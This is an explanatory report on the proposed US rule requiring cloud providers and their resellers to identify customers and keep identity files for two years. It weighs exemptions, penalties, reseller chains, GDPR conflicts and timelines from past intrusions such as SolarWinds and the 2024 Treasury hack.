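The provider would describe all this in a written application. The Secretary would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. They would consider whether the program suited the provider's size and responded well enough to the warning signs, and whether the provider supervised its resellers effectively, cooperated with law enforcement and worked with other providers to detect abuse. The proposal sets no deadline for a decision.

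A provider exempted under section 7.306 would have no duty under the proposal to keep identity files after an account closed. The section is inconsistent about how much an exemption would cover. Paragraph (b) exempts providers from the identification program and the reports on it. Paragraph (e) also exempts them from the department's compliance assessments, and paragraph (a) exempts them from everything except the AI training reports and the enforcement provisions. All three exempt them from section 7.302, which contains the two-year retention period.

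The deterrence program has no retention period of its own. BIS asked whether better retention of system and network logs should count towards an exemption, but the proposed text does not require it. An exempt provider could therefore delete a customer's name and payment details on the day the account closed. It would have some incentive to keep them, because the Secretary would consider whether it provided "forensic information" to investigators, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

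Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how well the monitoring works. If the Ohio company noticed the thief on 10 March and told the police, investigators could ask it to preserve the records before the account closed on 20 March. That would be better than finding the thief's file two years later. But if the monitoring missed the thief and a victim discovered the theft in August, the deterrence program would have failed and, because of the exemption, there might be no file.

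The proposal also does not specify whether a newly exempt provider could delete the files of accounts that had closed a month earlier, or how soon a provider that lost its exemption would have to create files for its existing customers. The provider would at least have to tell the department each year about changes to its program.

### Penalties for not keeping the file

Deleting a file too early would probably be a violation, even if the provider's written procedures were sound. Paragraph (e)(2) requires the provider itself to keep the records, and section 7.309 prohibits any conduct that the regulations forbid. Section 7.309 also prohibits "failing to implement or maintain" an identification program that meets the requirements, but it does not list early deletion as a separate offence.

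The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever is greater. If the violation involved a thief who rented one server for $40, the $250,000 figure would apply. If it involved a customer who had spent $2 million, the maximum could be $4 million. The proposal does not specify how to count violations. If the Ohio company deleted 100 files too early, that might count as a single failure to maintain its program or as 100 violations, with a combined maximum of at least $25 million.

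The $250,000 figure normally rises each year. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in federal funding left the government without price data for October 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, the freeze covers penalties that the Commerce Department administers, and agencies are to keep using the 2025 amounts.

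Only wilful violations would carry criminal penalties, up to a fine of $1 million, 20 years in prison for an individual, or both. BIS expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties, so a company that lost files through a software error would probably not be prosecuted. A provider facing a civil penalty would have 30 days to contest it in writing, and the Secretary would decide within another 30 days.

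Each year, a provider would have to certify that its program had complied with the rules since the last certification. If it had deliberately deleted files early, that statement would be false. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal department is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison in most cases.

The department might still not notice if a provider deleted identity files too early. It could demand a provider's written procedures within ten days and request an audit, but the proposal does not require providers to send it the files routinely. Unless an audit found that files were missing, the department might learn of the deletion only when investigators asked for one of them.

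## Who would hold the file when a reseller or foreign subsidiary is involved

Under the 2024 proposal, each company in a resale chain would normally keep a file only on its direct customer. In the earlier example, any file on the thief would therefore be in Warsaw.

The proposed rule's two-year retention period for customer identity files would clearly apply to a U.S. reseller. The text is unclear about foreign resellers, and a foreign subsidiary of a U.S. provider may have no duties under the rule.

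### U.S. resellers

If a hosting firm in Texas rents servers from the Ohio company and sublets one to the web designer in Lisbon, the Texas firm would have to keep her file for at least two years, because it is itself a U.S. provider.

The Texas firm would not have to write its own Customer Identification Program (CIP). Under paragraph (b) of section 7.302, a company that is "only a reseller" may agree with its U.S. supplier to adopt the supplier's program. The Texas firm would still have to apply the procedures to its own customers, and paragraph (b) does not transfer the files to the Ohio company. The two companies could presumably agree that the Ohio company would store the files, but the Texas firm would probably remain liable if they were lost. The word "only" seems to exclude a firm that owns a few servers and resells others from this option.

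BIS was unsure how many U.S. resellers there are, so it estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 U.S. companies. The low figure assumes there are no U.S. resellers, and the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020. About 99 percent of those have 500 or fewer employees. A small reseller might close before the two-year retention period ends, and the proposal has no rule about who would then take over its files.

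It can also be hard to tell who is a reseller. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worries that the term could cover any company that rents servers and builds a service on them, such as a website where people upload their CVs. The definitions seem to exclude that case, because a reseller has to pass on the rented computing itself, and someone who uploads a CV cannot install their own software. The coalition also wants BIS to count only resale that the original provider has expressly authorised. That would protect providers from responsibility for arrangements they don't know about, but it would also exclude customers who secretly sublet servers from the definition, and their users may be the hardest to identify.

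### Foreign resellers

The proposal would reach foreign resellers through their American suppliers. It would not regulate them directly, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*.

Instead, section 7.303 would require the Ohio company to ensure that the Warsaw firm has and follows a written customer identification program (CIP). The program would have to meet largely the same standards as an American one, so the Warsaw firm would have to ask the thief for a name, address and payment details and verify the thief's identity. The Ohio company would have to notify the Commerce Department before supplying a new foreign reseller, certify each reseller's program every year, and give the department a list of all its foreign resellers.

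The Ohio company would violate the rule if it kept dealing with a reseller that had no program. The Warsaw firm's main risk would be losing its servers. BIS could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers have that information.

### Whether the two years bind a foreign reseller

The two-year rule in paragraph (e)(2) names only U.S. providers, but four other provisions each apply parts of section 7.302, including paragraph (e), to a foreign reseller's program.

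| Provision | Its purpose | Paragraphs of section 7.302 it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7.302(c) | Requires U.S. providers to ensure that resellers have a program | (c), (d) and (e) |
| 7.303(b) | Sets the standard that providers must demand | (d), (e) and (f) |
| 7.303(e) | Requires providers to act when a reseller fails | (c), (d) and (e) |
| 7.305(a) | Lets the department inspect programs | (b) to (f) |

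Two points support binding resellers: none of the four makes an exception for paragraph (e)(2), and the rule's stated purpose applies to resellers too. Under Section 7.300, providers must keep records, and make their foreign resellers "do the same", to help law enforcement obtain them. If resellers were not bound, the Warsaw firm would have to create a file on the thief but could delete it the next day, which seems at odds with that purpose.

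The first argument against requiring foreign resellers to keep the file for two years is the proposed rule's wording. Paragraph (e)(1), which lists the contents of the record, mentions both U.S. providers and foreign resellers. Paragraph (e)(2), which sets the two-year period, mentions only U.S. providers, so the omission looks deliberate. It is also written as a direct order to a provider, whereas the paragraphs around it list what a program must contain. A reseller could therefore meet every program requirement without promising to keep anything for two years. In the preamble, BIS likewise names foreign resellers when it discusses making and protecting records, but not when it discusses how long to keep them. Arnold & Porter give the two-year period without specifying who has to observe it.

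A third, literal reading would require the Ohio company to keep the Warsaw firm's customer files itself. Paragraph (e)(2) requires U.S. providers to retain the records "required under paragraph (e)(1)", and those include records on people who buy from a foreign reseller. BIS probably did not intend this, because no provision makes a reseller hand over its files. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also says resellers would not want to share customer information, a "highly guarded, valuable asset", with a supplier who might also be a competitor.

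A foreign reseller would probably have to keep its files for some time, but the proposal does not appear to set a specific period. This is an inference from the requirement that the reseller's program include procedures for "maintaining" a record, which would be hard to reconcile with deleting files within days. A reseller that kept them for a year could argue that it had complied. The Ohio company could settle the period by requiring two years in its contract with the Warsaw firm. It would have good reason to, since it would face the penalty if the department read the rule more strictly. BIS could settle it for everyone by adding foreign resellers to paragraph (e)(2).

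The four provisions are also inconsistent about paragraph (f), which covers new owners and periodic rechecks. If the Warsaw firm never rechecked its customers' details, its program would not meet section 7.303(b) but might meet section 7.303(e).

### The written program and the customers' files

The department could require the Ohio company to produce the Warsaw firm's written CIP within ten calendar days, so the Ohio company would need to have a copy ready. The CIP might include a procedure for asking each customer for a passport and comparing the name with the one on the payment card, but it would not include the thief's name.

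The proposal contains no matching demand for the files themselves and does not mention audits of resellers. To get the thief's file, American investigators would have to persuade the Warsaw firm to hand it over or seek help from the Polish authorities. BIS was aware of this difficulty. Before restricting a country's access to U.S. cloud services, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider whether that country has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help each other obtain evidence) and how easily American officials have obtained information there.

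The department would learn a little about the Warsaw firm's customers from the yearly certification. The form would give the number of foreign customers whose identity the firm had not verified, when it opened each of their accounts, and when it would close them if the checks kept failing. This could reveal a careless reseller, but it would not help identify a customer who had passed the checks with a false name.

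Reports on AI training are the main exception. If a customer of the Warsaw firm agreed on 1 June to train a large AI model covered by the rule, the Warsaw firm would have to report it to the Ohio company by 16 June, and the Ohio company would have to file the report with the department by 1 July. The Ohio company would therefore receive the name, address, payment details and log-in addresses of someone who was not its customer.

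### Ending the relationship within 30 days

If the Ohio company received evidence that the Warsaw firm had no working CIP or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse, section 7.303(e) would require it to take steps to close the firm's account and to report any suspected attacks to the authorities. It would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the Warsaw firm had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of attacks.

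The proposal does not make clear when the 30 days start. Suppose the Ohio company receives evidence on 1 April 2028 that the Warsaw firm never asks customers for their names, and learns on 20 April that nothing has changed. Under the rule text, the 30 days seem to start when the company learns that the problem remains, so the deadline would be 20 May. Under the preamble, they seem to start with the first evidence, so the deadline would be 1 May. The preamble does not mention a chance to fix the problem.

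BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, asked BIS to drop the duty to close accounts, arguing that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether it is acting in good faith. The objection has some force, because a reseller that responds slowly to complaints may be dishonest or just understaffed. It is weaker when a reseller has no identification program, because the Ohio company could find that out by asking for the document.

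Closing the Warsaw firm's account could also make it harder to identify the thief. If the Ohio company closed the account on 20 May 2028, it would have to keep its own file on the Warsaw firm until at least 20 May 2030. The proposal does not cover the files held in Warsaw. Without the account, the Warsaw firm would no longer be a foreign reseller, and it would have already lost its servers, so that threat could not be used to make it keep the files. The files investigators most wanted might then be held by a company that had already proved unreliable and had little reason to keep them.

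The Ohio company could reduce this risk with a contract requiring resellers to keep their files for two years after the relationship ends, or to deposit copies with an independent company while the relationship lasts. The proposal would not require either clause. The Ohio company might still have to sue in Poland to enforce the contract, and a lawsuit would not recover a file that the Warsaw firm had already deleted.

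### Foreign subsidiaries and branches

A foreign subsidiary is a separate company that a U.S. company owns, while a foreign branch is an office of the U.S. company itself. The proposal's definition of a U.S. person covers companies organized under American law, "including foreign branches". If the Ohio company opened a branch in Frankfurt, the branch's customers would be the Ohio company's customers, and the two-year period would apply to their files. If it set up a German subsidiary there instead, the subsidiary would not be a U.S. provider.

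In the preamble to the proposed rule, BIS says that a foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. provider. It was agreeing with several commenters who had responded to its 2021 request for comments. They argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 executive order, which addresses threats from U.S. cloud products, not from those that foreign subsidiaries offer. The rule text does not mention subsidiaries, but it leads to the same result because a German subsidiary, for example, is not organized under U.S. law.

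This is a fair reading of the definitions, but the commenters' distinction between U.S. products and subsidiaries' products does not hold when a subsidiary sells its parent's service. The proposal defines a U.S. product as one owned by a U.S. person or operated on U.S. territory. If the German subsidiary rents out its Ohio parent's servers, it is offering a U.S. product, even though it is not a U.S. provider.

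The subsidiary might then count as a foreign reseller, meaning a foreign person that has set up an account to supply the service to others. A written agreement under which the subsidiary pays its parent for server capacity seems formal enough to count as an account, and the definition makes no exception for companies in the same group. This is an inference from the definitions, since BIS did not address the point. The subsidiary could object that this reading would undo BIS's decision to leave subsidiaries out, but BIS decided only that they are not U.S. providers.

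The subsidiary would probably not be a reseller if it only found customers for its parent. If customers signed their contracts with the Ohio company, they would be its customers, and it would have to keep their files.

### A chain from Ohio to Jakarta

Suppose the Ohio company owns the servers, and its German subsidiary buys capacity on them and resells it in its own name. One of the subsidiary's customers is a hosting firm in Singapore, which sublets a server to a games developer in Jakarta.

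The Singapore firm's position is even less certain than the subsidiary's. Under the rule text, it is a foreign reseller if it has an account, with no provider specified, for supplying U.S. cloud products to others. But in the preamble, BIS describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider", and the Singapore firm's account is with a German company. Section 7.303 covers resellers that a U.S. provider contracts with, enables or "otherwise" allows to resell its products, wording broad enough to include companies further down the chain. The Ohio company might therefore have to obtain a program from a firm it had never dealt with.

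| Company | File it would keep | Would the two years apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio company | On the German subsidiary | Yes |
| German subsidiary | On the Singapore firm, if the subsidiary is a foreign reseller (inference) | Unclear, because paragraph (e)(2) names only U.S. providers |
| Singapore firm | On the developer, if resellers further down the chain count (inference) | Unclear for the same reason |

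Only the file in Singapore would identify the developer, but the proposal protects that file least, and it could be the first to be deleted. If the developer closed the account on 1 June 2028 and the two-year retention period applied, the Singapore firm could delete the file after 1 June 2030. If the firm were still renting servers then, the subsidiary would still have a file on the firm. An investigator in 2031 could therefore trace the server from Ohio to Frankfurt to Singapore and find no record of the developer.

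American investigators would have a better chance of getting the subsidiary's file than the Singapore reseller's. Since 2018, the Stored Communications Act has required providers to disclose records within their "possession, custody, or control" even if the records are abroad. If the Ohio company can open its subsidiary's customer database, a court may well decide that the company controls those files, but the company is unlikely to control the files of an independent reseller.

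The duties depend on the corporate structure. If the Frankfurt office were a branch rather than a subsidiary, the Ohio company would be the Singapore firm's supplier. It would have to keep the Singapore firm's file for two years and secure its program, and the doubt about resellers further down the chain would disappear. If the subsidiary owned its own servers in Frankfurt, it would probably be offering a foreign product, and nobody in the chain would have duties under the proposal. A U.S. group could therefore avoid keeping files on many foreign customers by moving the servers and contracts to a foreign subsidiary. BIS could object that the parent still owns the servers indirectly, but the proposal does not define ownership that way.

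### Whether European law would allow the two years

The German subsidiary and the Warsaw firm would also have to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about individuals. The GDPR can apply to the Ohio company too when it offers its services to people in the EU, such as the designer in Lisbon.

Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation principle, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so two years is not automatically too long. But the organisation must be able to show why it needs each kind of data for that long, and BIS's brief justification would be of little help.

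It also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Article 6(1)(c) allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but Article 6(3) requires that obligation to come from EU or member state law. A U.S. regulation does not qualify by itself, even for the Ohio company, which would have to obey it. The German subsidiary has an even weaker case for using this ground, since its duty would come from a contract with its parent.

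European law may already require a company to keep part of the file. German businesses must keep invoices for several years for tax purposes, and an invoice normally shows the customer's name and address. This requirement would not justify keeping a passport copy or two years of log-in times.

For the rest of the file, the subsidiary's best legal ground is probably legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The subsidiary would have to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that the customer's rights do not outweigh the interest. The GDPR's introductory recitals list preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests. The subsidiary could argue that it needs old files to recognise banned customers who return under another name, or to investigate attacks that are discovered late.

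An EU subsidiary would have a weaker legal case for keeping the files if it kept them only for the police. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, treat sharing information with law enforcement as its own legitimate interest. This is a problem for the U.S. proposal because BIS justified the two-year retention period by law enforcement's need for the records. The subsidiary would have to show that its own security needs justify the same period, which would probably be easier for a name and card number than for every log-in by an honest customer. Customers can also object to this processing, and the subsidiary must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

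The other grounds are less useful. A contract with the customer justifies holding billing and contact details while the account is open, but seldom for two years after it closes. Consent is a poor basis because customers can withdraw it at any time, and it may be invalid if they had to give it to get a server.

*Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Regulation of IaaS Providers* (2021), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, notes that the department raised the GDPR in its request for comments that year. Some commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with the GDPR. In 2024 BIS replied in one sentence that it had sought consistency, either because the information is "not protected" or because the need to collect it falls within an exemption. The first explanation cannot be right for individuals, whose names, home addresses and log-in records are personal data. BIS did not identify the exemption.

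The trade group SIIA warned that the rules might go beyond what foreign data protection laws authorise, and that customers who refused to supply the information would choose non-American providers. BSA, another trade group, argued that keeping files for two years could cause "unnecessary tension" with allies that want companies to hold as little data as possible, and asked for a maximum of 90 days. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations, including one that represents German industry, predicted that foreign customers would suspect providers of collecting their details to share them with the police.

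The joint letter and SIIA's comments also warned of damage to the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from the EU to participating American companies. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's predecessor in 2020, largely because of U.S. surveillance. The warning is stronger for the AI training reports than for the identity files, because only the reports would go to the U.S. government automatically.

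A company subject to both US and EU rules could reduce the conflict by deleting each file as soon as the American two-year minimum ended. It could also keep a description of a passport instead of a copy, and restrict access to the file once the account had closed. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a US order to hand over the file would not be enforceable in the EU unless it rested on an international agreement, although the company may have other lawful grounds for sending the file to the United States.

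None of these steps would help if a European regulator decided that two years was too long to keep the file. Domain registrars can obtain waivers when their retention duties conflict with privacy law, but the proposed rule has no such waiver. The Secretary could exempt a U.S. provider from its duties regarding a particular foreign reseller, but only if the reseller had adequate measures against abuse, so a conflict with the GDPR would not be enough.

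## How long investigators take to reach a cloud account

A retention period has to last from the end of a cloud account until the provider receives the first preservation request or subpoena. It doesn't have to cover the whole investigation, because either one secures the records the provider still has. A six-year inquiry can succeed under a two-year retention period if investigators send one within two years of the account's end.

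Before investigators can get a customer's file, the victim has to notice the intrusion, somebody has to trace it to a provider, and investigators have to send the provider a request. Suppose the thief in the earlier example closes the account on 20 March 2027. The victim notices 300 days later, tracing the server takes 60 days, and the request takes another 10. It reaches the Ohio company on 24 March 2028, with almost a year of the two-year period left. If the thief had kept the account open until then, the company would have had the file even without a retention rule.

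Since BIS published no figures on these delays, court documents and government advisories on past intrusions are the best evidence, though they leave gaps.

### Five intrusions and their dates

Prosecutors usually disclose when attackers used a server and when a grand jury brought charges, but they rarely disclose when the FBI first contacted the hosting company.

| Intrusion | Last known use of a rented server | Discovery | First known legal process | Charge or attribution |
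|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hacking of the Democratic Party, 2016 | 20 June 2016 (Arizona server); September 2016 (servers used against cloud systems) | May 2016 | Not public | Charges on 13 July 2018 |
| SolarWinds | Not public | November to December 2020 | Not public; FBI investigations under way by 23 February 2021 | Attributed to Russia on 15 April 2021; no charges appear to be public |
| HAFNIUM | Not public; intrusions until June 2021 | Disclosed in March 2021 | Court-authorised clean-up of victims' computers, April 2021; requests to providers not public | Attributed to China in July 2021; sealed charges on 2 November 2023 |
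| Volt Typhoon | No rented server identified | Long-term access reported on 7 February 2024 | Disruption of a botnet, announced on 31 January 2024 | Attributed to China by February 2024 |
| US Treasury Department, 2024 | About 6 December 2024 | 8 December 2024 | By 4 March 2025 | Attributed to China on 30 December 2024; FBI named a suspect on 4 March 2025 |

When an indictment or affidavit describes a provider's records, its date at least sets a latest possible date for the first request.

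### Attackers who were still renting when victims noticed

In the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), prosecutors alleged that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the networks of two Democratic Party committees. The officers controlled their malware from a leased server in Arizona and moved stolen files to a leased computer in Illinois. Both committees realised in May 2016 that they had been hacked. The officers were still using the Arizona server on 20 June, when they deleted its logs, including the log-in history.

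An attacker who controls a rented server can wipe it, but normally can't wipe the hosting company's billing records. The GRU's deletions would have made those records more valuable. Investigators who had the server's address in May or early June could have asked for them while the account was apparently still in use.

The charges came two years and 23 days after the last known use of the Arizona server. If a two-year retention period had started on 20 June 2016, the hosting company could have deleted the file about three weeks before the indictment. The deletion would have made little difference, because prosecutors must have gathered their evidence on the servers before they filed the charges.

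HAFNIUM is a better example of how long a case can take after the first request. Microsoft, which named this Chinese hacking group, found that it operated mainly from leased virtual servers in the United States. In March 2021, the company disclosed the group's campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email software. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, the campaign compromised more than 12,700 US organisations. The department's charges cover intrusions up to June 2021, so some of the group's accounts were probably open when investigators started looking.

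Prosecutors filed the indictment, *United States of America v. Xu Zewei* (2023), under seal on 2 November 2023. Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025, and he appeared in a Texas court in April 2026, five years after Microsoft's disclosure. The hosting companies did not need to keep their files for those five years, as long as investigators copied or preserved them near the start.

### The Treasury intrusion

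The most useful timeline comes from an FBI affidavit that the Justice Department (2025) released. Hackers used a key stolen from a software supplier to enter Treasury Department computers between about 2 September and 6 December 2024. The supplier alerted the Treasury on 8 December. By 4 March 2025, 86 days later, the FBI had traced some of the addresses used in the attack to a server provider, obtained account records and linked them to Yin Kecheng, a Chinese hacker whom a grand jury had first charged in 2018. The FBI did not name the provider or its country.

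Some of the servers came from a rented account opened on 29 September 2024. Even if Yin had closed the account on 6 December, the first request would have come within 88 days of the closure, so the provider would still have had the identity file under any of the retention periods being discussed.

The FBI also connected Yin to two older accounts at the same provider. One dated from May 2021 and was last known to have created new servers on 5 August 2023. If the provider had counted 15 months from that date, it could have deleted the file after 5 November 2024, a month before anyone told the Treasury Department about the break-in. A two-year period would have required the provider to keep the file until 5 August 2025.

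Losing that file might not have hidden Yin's identity, because the payment for the newest account led to the same source of funds. But investigators would have had more difficulty connecting him to thefts from another victim in July and August 2021. The FBI may also have obtained the older records before the Treasury intrusion, since it had been tracking him for years. August 2023 is only a lower limit, because the servers may have run for months afterward.

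The affidavit also describes an account that Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold data that Yin stole, opened with Vultr, a Florida cloud company, on 26 July 2017. It was still active on 27 January 2025, seven and a half years later, so a retention period would not have begun. The FBI agent wrote that hackers often keep such accounts for as long as they think the police haven't noticed, because buying new ones costs money and creates another chance of being identified. BIS, by contrast, describes attackers who constantly move to new servers. Both patterns probably occur, and the retention period matters mainly for accounts that attackers abandon.

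### Intrusions that went unnoticed for a year or more

In the SolarWinds case, attackers added a backdoor to an update of Orion, a widely used network management program. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, described the timing at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The attackers ran a test with harmless code in October 2019 and began distributing the backdoor in March 2020. FireEye found it in December 2020, after assigning almost 100 people to investigate a break-in at FireEye itself.

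CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reports that the attackers used rented virtual private servers, often with addresses in the victim's country, and frequently changed the final address in the chain. Amazon's cloud division acknowledged in CRN's *AWS* that the attackers had used its servers and those of several other providers.

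No account dates are public, so this example assumes that the attackers rented a server only for the dry run and closed the account on 31 October 2019. The FBI had criminal investigations under way by the Senate hearing on 23 February 2021. Under a 15-month retention period, the provider could have deleted the identity file on 31 January 2021, after FireEye's discovery but before the hearing. The file's survival would have depended on how quickly investigators traced that one server. A two-year period would have given them until 31 October 2021.

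Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, stayed hidden for much longer. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory reproduced by the Australian Signals Directorate, reports that the group had access to some victims' systems for "at least five years". If the group had rented a server for the break-in and closed the account on 7 February 2019, exactly five years before the advisory, a two-year retention period would have expired in February 2021, a five-year period on the day of the advisory, and a seven-year period two years after it.

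Although the Volt Typhoon case shows that discovery can take five years, it may not be a case for longer retention. The Maryland Department of Information Technology (2024) notes that the group hid behind a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, made up largely of outdated routers in homes and small offices. The owner of such a router is another victim, and no cloud provider has a file on the person who hijacked it.

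### Which files would have survived

The table tests one account from each set of facts above, plus the older Yin account. It counts from each account's last known use, as if the account ended then, which is the harshest assumption for investigators. Entries marked "invented" use the assumed accounts in the SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon examples.

| Account | End of account | Date of first request | 15 months | Two years | Five years | Seven years |
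|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU server in Arizona | 20 June 2016 | Unknown, before 13 July 2018 | Probably | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| SolarWinds dry run (invented) | 31 October 2019 | 23 February 2021 (assumed) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon entry (invented) | 7 February 2019 | 7 February 2024 (assumed) | No | No | Only just | Yes |
| Treasury, newest account | 6 December 2024 | By 4 March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
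| Treasury, oldest account | 5 August 2023 | After 8 December 2024 (assumed) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HAFNIUM is missing because the dates of its accounts and of the requests are not public. None of the real accounts clearly needed more than two years, and only the oldest Treasury account might have needed more than 15 months.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its detection "dwell time". Mandiant, which Google owns, found a median of 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, averaged 393 days.

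For a rough test using these figures, suppose an attacker closes the account on the day of the break-in, and investigators need 70 days after detection to trace the server and send a request, as in the opening example.

| Type of intrusion | Dwell time | Request arrives after | Left of 15 months (about 456 days) | Left of two years (730 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, median | 14 days | 84 days | 372 days | 646 days |
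| Espionage, median | 122 days | 192 days | 264 days | 538 days |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | 463 days | None; 7 days late | 267 days |

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that an attacker keeps the account for only a day, since most need a server for longer. But it is too optimistic for the slowest cases, because half of espionage intrusions last longer than the median and some BRICKSTORM intrusions must have lasted longer than 393 days. The figures also cover only Mandiant's customers, which found an intrusion and could pay for help, so they leave out victims that never notice one.

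A long dwell time also means that the victim's own logs, which often lead investigators to the provider, may be gone. A provider's retention period can't fix that. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations with the usual 90 days of logs can't see how a 400-day intrusion began. CISA recommended at least 180 days of logs for organisations running Orion. If a victim deletes its logs after 180 days and discovers the break-in after 393 days, the Ohio company may have a complete file on the first server without anyone knowing to request it.

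Investigators can sometimes find the address elsewhere, such as in another victim's better logs or on a server the FBI has already searched. In Mandiant's cases, 34 percent of victims first learned of the intrusion from an outside organisation, so someone else sometimes has the evidence first. Still, for ordinary victims with short logs, requiring providers to keep identity files for five years instead of two may help very little.

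### Requests that cross borders

There seem to be few recent public figures on how long it takes to obtain a file through another country's authorities. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. That estimate is old and covers requests to the United States rather than from it, so it is only a rough guide to how long an American investigator's request would take in Warsaw.

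The file can still be available after a ten-month wait. The United States and Poland both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly, before it sends the formal request. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days, and longer once the formal request arrives. The retention period therefore only has to last until the preservation request.

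A chain of resellers is harder to investigate, because investigators can only ask companies they know about to preserve records. Suppose the thief rented from a firm in Singapore, which rented from the Warsaw firm, which rented from the Ohio company. The table assumes that the two-year period applies to every company in the chain and that the victim takes as long to notice as the average BRICKSTORM victim.

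| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Thief closes the account in Singapore | 20 March 2027 |
| Victim notices, 393 days later | 16 April 2028 |
| Ohio company identifies the Warsaw firm, 30 days later | 16 May 2028 |
| Polish authorities supply the name of the Singapore firm, ten months later | 16 March 2029 |
| Singapore firm may delete the thief's file | After 20 March 2029 |

Investigators would have four days to get a preservation request to Singapore. The earlier request to Poland would have preserved the Warsaw firm's file on the Singapore firm, but not the Singapore firm's file on the thief. If the chain had one more reseller, two years would be too short. That risk is the best argument for a longer period, though it applies to the companies that the 2024 proposal binds least clearly.

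Some attackers avoid American providers. *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, the Justice Department's 2023 indictment of Yin and Zhou, lists servers leased from two foreign companies between June 2018 and July 2020. The conspirators paid for servers with 15 bitcoin transfers, totaling about $466, through an American payment processor. A US retention rule for cloud providers would not cover those foreign companies unless they were reselling American services. Investigators might have obtained the processor's records more easily than the hosting companies' files.

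### Should the file last as long as the power to prosecute?

Federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most crimes, including most computer fraud. The period normally starts when the crime is complete, and an indictment filed under seal generally meets the deadline. If the thief's crime ended on 20 March 2027, prosecutors would have until 20 March 2032. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider could delete the file three years before that deadline.

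The gap can be wider because a court can pause the limitation period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad, and the proposed retention period has no matching pause. It can also be wider for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions. Congress doubled the limitation period for those violations from five years to ten on 24 April 2024.

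The Treasury Department's sanctions office responded by requiring anyone who engages in a transaction covered by its sanctions rules to keep records of it for ten years instead of five. The change took effect on 12 March 2025 and could already affect a few cloud files. If the Ohio company rented a server to a person under sanctions, it would apparently have to keep the record of that transaction for ten years, whatever BIS decided.

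BIS has less reason to do the same, even though the 2024 proposal relies on IEEPA for its penalties, because sanctions records serve a different purpose. The company that keeps them is often the one the government is investigating, and its records may be the main evidence of whether it broke the law. Investigators may not suspect anything until the ninth year. In a hacking case, the cloud provider is usually a witness. Once investigators have copied its file, they no longer need the provider to keep it, even if the trial is ten years away.

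The limitation period therefore limits how long a file is likely to be useful for a prosecution, but it doesn't show how long a provider should keep the file. The exception would be a crime discovered in its fourth year, when prosecutors could still bring charges but a two-year file would be gone. Intelligence agencies and network defenders may also want a file after it is too late to charge anyone, since they can use it to connect past and current attacks.

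However, BIS would have its own problem enforcing the identification rules. If the Ohio company broke them in 2028, the government would have until 2038 to seek a penalty, but by then the company could lawfully have deleted most of the customer files that would prove the violation.

### Which fields identified the attackers

The names on the accounts were mostly false. GRU officers leased servers as "Ward DeClaur" and "Mike Long", and some of the addresses they gave vendors were gibberish, such as "usa Denver AZ". Zhou's Vultr account was under the name Charles Long. Yin allegedly registered internet domains as "Fork Latin", with an address on a French street that appears to be in a different city from the one he gave.

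Investigators got much further with the other details:

| Detail | GRU, 2016 | Yin | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Same pool of bitcoin paid for servers, domains and a private network account | Same source paid for three server accounts and led to an account in his own name | Twelve cards, ten of them in his own name and one in his wife's |
| Email | One address linked a rented server to a tool used in the phishing emails | Address on the payment source was his | Address on payments matched his online accounts |
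| Telephone | No link published | Number on the payment source was his | No link published |
| Log-in address | Private network account used to log in to the Twitter account that publicised the leak | Address used to log in to one server account created another the same day | No link published |
| Address assigned to a rented server | No link published | Connected the Treasury intrusion to a server account | Connected a Skype account to the Vultr account |

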